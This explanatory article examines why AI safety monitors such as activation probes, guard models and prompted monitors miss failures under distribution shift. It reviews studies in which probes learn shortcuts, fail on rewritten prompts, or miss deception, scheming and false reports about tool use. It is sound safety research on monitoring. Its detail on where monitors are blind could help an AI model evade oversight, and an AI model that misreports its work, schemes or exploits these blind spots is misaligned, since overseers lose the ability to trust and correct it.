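# Why larger AI monitors can miss the same failures: data limits and capacity limits under distribution shift

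## Monitors, capacity and coverage

A monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags those that look harmful or misaligned. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors because some users can still get harmful responses from a model trained to refuse them. A model can also misbehave without prompting from the user, for example by reporting that a tool worked when it failed. When a monitor flags something, the company may block the response, pass the conversation to a more expensive check, or ask a person to look at it.

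Developers train many monitors on labelled examples, but the traffic these monitors process in use differs from those examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and data from the new source out-of-distribution (OOD). A monitor can do well on data like its training data and still miss whole kinds of failure on OOD data. A larger monitor sometimes catches these failures, but it can miss the same ones as the smaller monitor if the fault lies in the training examples.

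### Types of monitor

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the activations of a frozen language model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the conversation. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

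A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. It reads the text of the prompt, the response or both, and does all its own computation, so a larger guard model needs more compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compares guard models that use between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the model they protect. It assigns two of its three probe designs an illustrative figure of 0.1%. The third uses about 3%, because the protected model has to process an extra question at the end of each prompt.

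A prompted monitor is a general language model that is instructed to judge a conversation but not trained for the task. It is convenient because it needs no labelled examples, but it tends to be large. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of the service.

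The three types of monitor differ less in quality than in the compute they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes, fine-tuned models and prompted models on conversations unlike the synthetic ones used for training. The probes did about as well as fine-tuned or prompted models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with around a millionth of the compute. Prompted models of 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

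All three types were in use in 2026. Google ran misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the agents' tool use and reasoning and send suspicious sessions to people.

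### Recall, AUROC and coverage

Most monitors give each conversation a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer picks. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that are flagged, and recall is the share of harmful conversations that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without its false positive rate. The tolerable false positive rate is usually small, because at 1%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

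Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, choose a threshold t so that the monitor's score S(x) exceeds t for 1% of safe conversations x drawn from the training distribution. Recall on a set of harmful conversations is then the fraction of them that score above t. The false-positive rate is 1% only on traffic like the training data. When the researchers translated benign conversations into Swahili, a monitor that combined a guard model with a detector of unusual activations flagged 98.4% of them.

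AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful example above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it can mislead badly at the strict thresholds that developers need. A monitor that ranks every harmful conversation above 95% of the benign ones and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches nothing at a 1% false positive rate. Real monitors show a milder form of this problem. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues favoured had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the test data, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a variant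 of AUROC that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Recall averaged over different kinds of failure can also mislead. Coverage is the share of failures a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate, measured separately for each kind. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark that allows this measurement. They trained guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure, then tested the models on those seven. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The last column adds a perplexity detector, which raises the score of text that a language model trained on safe conversations predicts poorly.

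| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard model with perplexity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% |
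| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% |

The average rises by more than four points, but recall on insecure code stays effectively at zero (0.1% of the 1,998 test conversations is about two), and recall on hidden tool use falls. The average also slightly overstates how well both monitors catch unseen failures, because it includes the familiar ones in the top row. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, it rises from 31.3% to 36.3%. A developer who worried mainly about coding agents would learn almost nothing from either figure.

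A monitor with a poor average may still catch more of an important kind of failure than one with a better average. Feng and colleagues also prompted a 9-billion-parameter model that they had trained to follow general instructions, without safety labels. It averaged only 18.2%, but it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, five times as much as the guard model.

### Three senses of capacity

A monitor's capacity is how complex a rule it can express. "A larger monitor" can mean a probe with more parameters, a probe that reads a larger model, a larger guard model, or a larger prompted monitor. Results for one of these do not carry over to the others.

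Adding parameters to the probe itself takes the least compute. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two probe designs on a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller has 3,584 weights and reads a single layer at the last token, while the larger has 100,352 and reads every layer at every token. Other probes add parameters by passing the activations through a small neural network or by using several attention heads, each of which learns its own weighting of the tokens.

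Reading a larger model changes what the probe has to work with, even if its design stays the same. Wu and Wei attached the larger of their two probes to seven models of the Qwen2.5 family and asked it to tell true factual statements from false ones, with a million labelled examples each time. They measured error as 1 − AUROC. It fell from 0.18 on the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on the one with 72 billion, close to the power law

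E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%. With fewer labels the error sits above this floor, and Wu and Wei fit the excess with a second formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

Here D is the number of labels and B is a constant, about 3,400 for this task and model family. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14. Roughly 0.10 of that is the floor, which more labels of the same sort cannot lower. The rest would shrink with more labels. Larger models approach their floor with fewer labels. The smallest model needed 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its floor, while the largest needed only 240. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples and were constructed the same way, and neither formula has a term for distribution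 shift.

For guard models and prompted monitors, capacity is the size of the monitor model itself. Feng and colleagues found that average recall rose with size within each of two model families. But in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model did worse than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from another developer. Parameter counts are therefore a fair measure of capacity only among models that are otherwise alike.

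A monitor can use a large model's activations even if developers train only a small part of that model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the largest model in their study as a jailbreak classifier. It performed about as well as a separate guard model that needed 25% as much compute to run as the large model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, so on that task, access to the large model's activations mattered more than the number of layers trained.

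### An accounting of missed failures

Take a shifted distribution, a fixed false positive rate and a fixed input, meaning the information the monitor receives. Let R be the recall of the trained monitor. Let R_best be the recall of the best rule that this monitor could express if someone set its parameters perfectly for the shifted distribution. Let R_any be the recall of the best rule of any complexity on the same input. Then

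1 − R = (1 − R_any) + (R_any − R_best) + (R_best − R).

The left side is the share of failures the monitor misses. The terms on the right are, in order, the evidence limit, the capacity limit and the data limit. None of these terms can be negative, because the trained rule is one the monitor can express, and the rules it can express are a subset of all possible rules. Statistical learning theory has long divided error similarly, into irreducible error, approximation error and estimation error.

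Suppose 1,000 harmful conversations arrive, all of a kind absent from the training data. The trained monitor catches 400. The best rule it could express would catch 900, and the best rule of any kind would catch 950. Of the 600 misses, 500 are due to the data limit, 50 to the capacity limit and 50 to the evidence limit.

Now the developer trains a larger monitor on the same examples. Its best rule would catch 940, but training leads it to much the same rule as before, and it again catches 400. The capacity limit falls from 50 conversations to 10, the data limit rises from 500 to 540, and the number of misses stays the same. If the extra capacity lets the monitor follow accidental patterns in the training data more closely, it might do worse and catch only 350, which would raise the data limit to 590.

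A similar trade-off can occur without a distribution shift when labels are scarce. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei found that their smaller probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, while their larger probe reached a lower error with plenty of labels. The two probes also read different activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of probe size.

The evidence limit depends on what the developer lets the monitor see. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers. A classifier of any size may be unable to recognise the substitution if it sees only the answer. After the researchers gave the classifier the whole exchange, testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts (0.0089, down from 0.0187). Part of the improvement may be due to capacity, since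 the new classifier also used a larger model to judge outputs.

For probes, the simplest convention for separating limits of evidence from limits of capacity is to treat the conversation as the input and the frozen model as part of the monitor. Information that is present in the conversation but poorly represented in the activations then falls under the capacity limit, since a probe on a larger model might recover it. A drop in a probe's score is not enough to tell which limit caused it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example from outside safety monitoring, in which probes read two numerical quantities from a model's activations. The probes explained 64% of the variance in each quantity on familiar data, but only 40% and 34% after a shift. The raw scores are consistent with either a degraded representation in the model or less information about the quantities in the new data.

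The data limit is the loss that better training examples could remove, but it also depends on the training procedure. Usually many rules fit the training data about equally well, and the procedure affects which one the monitor learns. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The results on shifted test data varied, and the best of the 100 runs often did much better there than the run with the best validation score.

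The accounting works for one kind of failure or for a mixture. However, a small monitor might be able to express a good rule for either insecure code or sycophancy, but not for both at once. Its capacity limit on the mixture is then larger than an estimate from the separate figures, so a developer who wants a single monitor for everything should calculate R_best for one rule that covers the whole mixture.

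Developers can't observe R_best directly, so they estimate it with a ceiling test, training the same monitor on data from the shifted distribution. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports such a test for probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations, written from a general description of the task, reached a mean AUROC of 0.71. Probes of the same design reached 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data by cross-validation, so that no probe was scored on its own training examples.

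## How a monitor learns a feature that merely accompanies the target

In Checkervarty's ceiling test, the probes trained on synthetic conversations learned a rule far from the best one they could express. A common cause of such gaps is a shortcut, which is a rule that relies on a spurious feature. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but not in general.

### Rules that fit the training data equally well

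Researchers knew about this problem long before they monitored language models, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture). In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these cases under the term "shortcut learning". In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

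In one small demonstration, a three-layer network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once location no longer predicted the label.

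An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish these three rules, because the held-out pictures have the same layout as the training pictures. More pictures from the same source wouldn't help either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The network's design can matter, though. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations to every part of a picture, could not have learned the location shortcut. Limiting the rules the network could express would have helped more here than adding to them.

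D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described the same difficulty as a property of the training procedure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in monitors when they repeated their training runs.

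A toy example shows how a probe ends up with the wrong rule. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training set is a question and every benign prompt is a command. Let q be +1 for a question and −1 for a command, and let h be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. Suppose also that the model's activations represent both features, but form three times as strongly as harm. The probe then receives the pair (3q, h) and computes the score

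s = 3aq + bh,

where a and b are weights that it learns. It flags a prompt if s is above zero. In the training set q always equals h, so s = (3a + b)h, and the training loss depends only on the sum 3a + b. A probe with a = 0 and b = 10 judges by harm alone. A probe with a = 10/3 and b = 0 judges by form alone. Both have the same loss on the training set, and both get every held-out prompt from the same source right.

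Gradient descent, the standard training method, breaks the tie by giving the stronger feature a larger weight. If the weights start at zero, every training example moves them in the direction (3, 1), so a ends up three times as large as b and the score is proportional to 9q + h. The table gives the scores for the four possible kinds of prompt, two of which never appeared in training.

| Prompt | In training set | Score | Flagged |
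|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| Benign question | No | 8 | Yes |
| Harmful command | No | −8 | No |
| Benign command | Yes | −10 | No |

The probe misses every harmful command and flags every benign question. Its AUROC is still 0.75 if the four kinds of prompt are equally common, because it ranks harmful prompts above benign ones of the same form. The probe has learned something about harm, but its score depends more on form.

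A larger monitor can express both rules and many mixtures of them, but all of them fit the training set equally well, so the extra capacity doesn't favor the harm rule. Probing a larger model might help, depending on which features that model represents more strongly. If both features become three times as strong, the pattern in the table stays the same. If only harm becomes six times as strong, the score is proportional to 9q + 36h and the probe classifies all four kinds correctly. If only form becomes stronger, the probe relies on the shortcut even more.

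Different training data would help more reliably. After the developer adds a single harmful command, no rule based on form alone fits the training set, and gradient descent eventually approaches a rule that ignores form, though this may take a long time. If 1% of the training examples break the pattern, the first training step still moves the weights in a ratio of 2.94 to 1, barely different from before. If the developer stops training early or penalises large weights, the monitor may keep most of the shortcut.

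### The preference for simple features

In the toy example, the probe relied on form because the activations represented it more strongly. Networks with hidden layers also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the extent of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify the data using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side, and four if the positive and negative examples lie in five alternating bands.

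To find out which features a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one set of features among the test examples and left the rest in place. In one experiment, the data had one simple, one-piece feature and 249 complex, five-band features, and each of the 250 predicted the label perfectly. A network with 2,000 hidden units relied entirely on the simple feature. Shuffling that feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the other 249 had no effect. The network had enough capacity and examples to learn the complex features. When the simple feature was removed from such datasets, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

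The bias can persist even if the training data favour the complex features. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. All six had test accuracy between 94.0% and 94.9%, which fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. All six had reached 100% when trained without it. Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. Memorising exceptions is also one way extra parameters can worsen reliance on a spurious feature.

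Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, including ones with far more parameters than they need. After training, the weights on the simple feature are large, while those on the complex one have barely moved from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined simplicity bias in such networks and showed that it occurs.

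These results come mainly from artificial data. The most realistic test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs. Applying the results to monitors requires assuming that spurious features are usually simpler than the target, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. For a probe, a feature's simplicity depends on how the activations represent it. A language model may need many layers to work out that a request is harmful, but if it then represents harm along one strong direction, harm is as simple a feature for the probe as punctuation.

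### Harmfulness probes and the form of a prompt

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful prompts had learned to detect harm. They trained linear classifiers on last-layer activations from seven models in three families, taken at the last token of the prompt. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98% for every model.

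The researchers then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains only benign ones. The table shows the percentage of each dataset that the probes flagged. This is recall at the classifier's default threshold for HarmBench and AdvBench, and the false positive rate for Dolly. Columns marked B are for probes trained with BeaverTailsEval, and columns marked F are for probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions.

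| Model | HarmBench (B) | AdvBench (B) | Dolly (B) | HarmBench (F) | AdvBench (F) | Dolly (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
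| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

In the Gemma and Llama families, recall fell with model size in all eight comparisons. Qwen's results were mixed. The 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one throughout, but worse than the 14-billion one when the harmful prompts came from BeaverTailsEval. Several probes flagged benign prompts more often than harmful ones. For example, the Llama 3.1 70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of benign Dolly prompts but only 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

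The toy example may be close to what happened. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and most Alpaca prompts are commands. HarmBench and AdvBench prompts are also mostly commands, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would miss most of them. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they looked for shortcuts in several other ways.

A naive Bayes baseline, which only counts words and short sequences of words and has no access to meaning, reached between 84% and 100% accuracy on the same in-distribution tests, and usually more than 95%. High accuracy on such a test is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything deeper than vocabulary, though it doesn't show that the probe uses vocabulary either.

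In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful prompts but keep the rest of their wording, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes on three models classified only 8% to 37% of these benign prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the benign versions of two datasets to change their sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a computer process.

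The test on rewritten prompts is good evidence of a shortcut, since the probes flagged most prompts that had the form of their harmful training examples but not the content. The paraphrasing test is weaker evidence because its prompts are all benign. A probe that flagged nothing would get a perfect score, and the results on HarmBench show that these probes flag few prompts that look unfamiliar. Paraphrased harmful prompts would have been a useful comparison, because the probes should miss many of them if they depend on sentence patterns.

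Making the probe larger did not remove the problem. On Gemma 3 4B, Wang and colleagues compared two linear classifiers with a small neural network of 100 hidden units. All three reached 99.0% accuracy in distribution but only about 23% to 30% on the rewritten prompts. On the paraphrased prompts, the neural network reached 90.2%, against 82.7% for the original linear classifier. Using an earlier layer did not help either. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, recall on AdvBench was 23.3% at the first layer, 31.7% at the middle one and 41.7% at the last.

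The prompts contained the information needed to recognise the harm. Wang and colleagues asked three of the smaller models whether each prompt was safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four datasets. Gemma 3 4B recognised the harm in 98.5% of HarmBench prompts when asked, while probes on the same model caught 29.5% or 7.5%. An evidence limit therefore can't explain the misses. A capacity limit is harder to exclude, because a model asked about safety may compute something that is absent from its activations when it only reads the prompt.

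A ceiling test would address this, and the study contains something close to one. Probes on Gemma 3 4B trained with HarmBench and Alpaca reached 98.6% accuracy on held-out prompts from those datasets. A linear rule on the activations can therefore separate the two datasets, which suggests a data limit. But this rule may also be a shortcut, because the same probes flagged about three quarters of the HarmBench prompts from which GPT-4o had removed the harm. A ceiling test can overstate what a monitor could do if the test's own data contain a spurious feature.

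The study's design also limits what one can conclude about model size. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset and a single source of benign training prompts, so the probes had little opportunity to learn what harmless requests have in common. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so their probes had more weights to fit with the same few hundred examples. The study reports recall only at the default threshold, so part of the drop in recall with size may come from an overall shift in scores rather than a worse ranking. Probes trained on filtered synthetic data have generalised much better, so these results apply mainly to probes trained on narrow datasets.

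### Lie detectors that differ in their training data

If shortcuts come from the training data, probes of the same type should fail in different ways when trained on different examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) makes this comparison with eight linear probes rebuilt from earlier work on truth, lies and deception, one of them in two versions. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and somewhat in which tokens they use and how their weights are computed.

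The test uses 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The assistant's answers are true and the characters' answers are false. In this form of the test, the system prompt (the instructions that set up the conversation) reveals the label, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting that the model is playing a character.

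The shared-persona prefill condition removes the shortcut by placing both answers under the character's system prompt. The flat-earther then gives the true answer in one copy of the conversation and the false answer in the other. A probe that detects falsehood should still rank the true answer higher.

They also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against a different feature that might accompany it:

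- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually more probable under the model than false ones. Here the conversation is a game that rewards wrong answers, and after many rounds of them the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets and the false answer is in square ones, so only the false answer follows the instruction.

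The next table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| Training data of the probe | Own system prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
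| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful, no labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| A nearly identical contrast, with labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
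| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One question: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One question: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements in chat format plus forced-opposite answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes look adequate in the first column of figures, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but two of those fall below chance under a shared persona. On the compliance test, all but one of the older probes rank false answers above true ones, and the exception does so in the first column instead. The older probes seem to have learned something closer to "the response does what the prompt asked" than to truth.

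Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the drops in score under a shared persona. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the helpful assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Under that prompt, the true answer is again more probable and fits the instructions.

The new probe, in the last row, is also linear. Its additional training examples are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. Both answers appear in the data, and the label depends only on which is factually correct. The false answer is both compliant and far more probable, so a probe that relied on compliance or probability would get these examples wrong. Adding these examples on the same topics as before raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.975 under a shared persona. The probe type and the model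 stayed the same, so the older probe's misses on these two tests were mostly due to a data limit.

The new probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the new examples to break those two correlations. The persona results are better evidence, since no characters appear in the training data. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the two Gemma models, except for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, where it scored 0.693. Under a shared persona on Gemma 3, the probe trained on truthful and false replies to the same prompt did better than the new one, scoring 0.934 against 0.900.

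Other spurious features probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three of the smaller tests but only 0.171 under a shared persona. Something else caused the drop, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it was.

The amount of training data did not predict which correlations a probe had picked up. The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt had the largest training set, with 129,776 responses, but the lowest score on Llama's compliance test. Its design still helped. Both replies in a pair shared a system prompt, so the prompt could not indicate the label, and the probe stayed fairly stable under a shared persona. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a separate study of deception probes, also found that the training setup matters most, attributing 70% of a probe's performance to the instructions given to the model during the probe's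 training.

Whether all these failures count as shortcuts depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, reasoning that a false answer can harm users whatever produced it. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive might not call a model a liar for playing a flat-earther on request. For that purpose, a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would be closer to the target. The compliance test doesn't depend on the definition, because a wrong sum is wrong under either one.

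### Deception probes on models of different sizes

Von Klinski and colleagues compared training data, and their three models come from different families or generations, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four models from a single family, Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

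Kumar then changed the style of the responses in eight ways, including pirate speech, slang, poetry and formal academic prose. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, on the 27-billion one. From these figures alone, larger models seem harder to monitor.

The pattern disappeared with better training data. Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested the probes on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model's activations had contained a usable signal that the probe trained on plain text missed. By the accounting above, nearly all of the loss on the larger model was due to a data limit. The earlier means cover all eight styles and the later ones only four, but this difference can't account for a rise from 0.485 to 0.983.

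However, the recovered signal may not be deception. In this dataset, the system prompt always reveals the label, as in the first column of von Klinski and colleagues' results. A probe could ignore style and still detect only that the model had been told to lie. The models gave correct answers in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. The probes also transferred poorly between this dataset and others with role-play or pressure to lie, and choosing a better layer did not fix that. Training on several styles removes a shortcut based on style, but not one that all the styles share.

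Other studies found clearer benefits from size, mostly without a distribution shift. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used linear probes to choose which of a model's responses a trusted reviewer should check during training. With probes set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The probes' training data matched the data they classified.

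Mismatched training data raised the probes' false positive rates even on large models. At 90% recall, a probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama 70B, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen 32B, the false positive rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. Hollinsworth and colleagues report this comparison for only one model size in each family, so it doesn't show whether the increase grows or shrinks with size. They advise developers to invest in varied training data for the detector before investing in scale.

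A small model may also lack a signal for a probe to read. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to distinguish honest arguments from deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy was 70% to 80% on models with more than 7 billion and above 90% on versions trained to reason. A model that doesn't know the right answer can hardly represent an argument for a wrong one as deceptive, so better examples would do little to improve a probe on it.

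Size might help under distribution shift as well. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes with perfect AUROCs in distribution reached at most 0.706 on role-play conversations. A similar probe from Apollo Research, on Llama 3.3 70B, had scored 0.964 on this kind of data, and the paper suggests scale as a plausible reason. But what appears to be the same type of probe on the same model fell to 0.438 under a different shift, in von Klinski and colleagues' shared-persona test.

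No one has yet run the experiment that would best separate the two causes, which would train probes on models of many sizes, with both narrow and decorrelated data, and test them all on the same shifted data. Kumar's test of styles comes closest, but it has results with broader training data for only two model sizes. There is even less evidence on the size of the probe itself. The only larger probe that any of these studies tested under shift is Wang and colleagues' network of 100 hidden units, on a single small model. It shows that a modest increase in the probe's capacity can fail to remove a shortcut, but we can't infer from it what a much larger probe would do with more varied data.

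### Fine-tuned detectors and restricted probes

Larger classifiers learn shortcuts too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a conversation contained a lie, training on half of their lie types and holding out the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than simply asking the model. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike on the surface. For example, training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped detect deliberately weak chess play, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

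Combining more types of lie in the training set did not improve transfer to new types. Von Klinski and colleagues and Kumar did get gains from broader data, but their added examples broke a particular correlation or varied the style while the task stayed the same. A mixture of lie types, each with its own giveaway, may just let a large detector learn several shortcuts. Noisy labels are another possible reason, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

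Prompted monitors did improve with size in this study. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 AUROC, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt. A prompted monitor isn't trained on labelled examples of the task, so it can't learn a shortcut from them. The comparison still isn't a clean test of size, because the two models come from different families and Hopkins and colleagues collected lies separately from each family.

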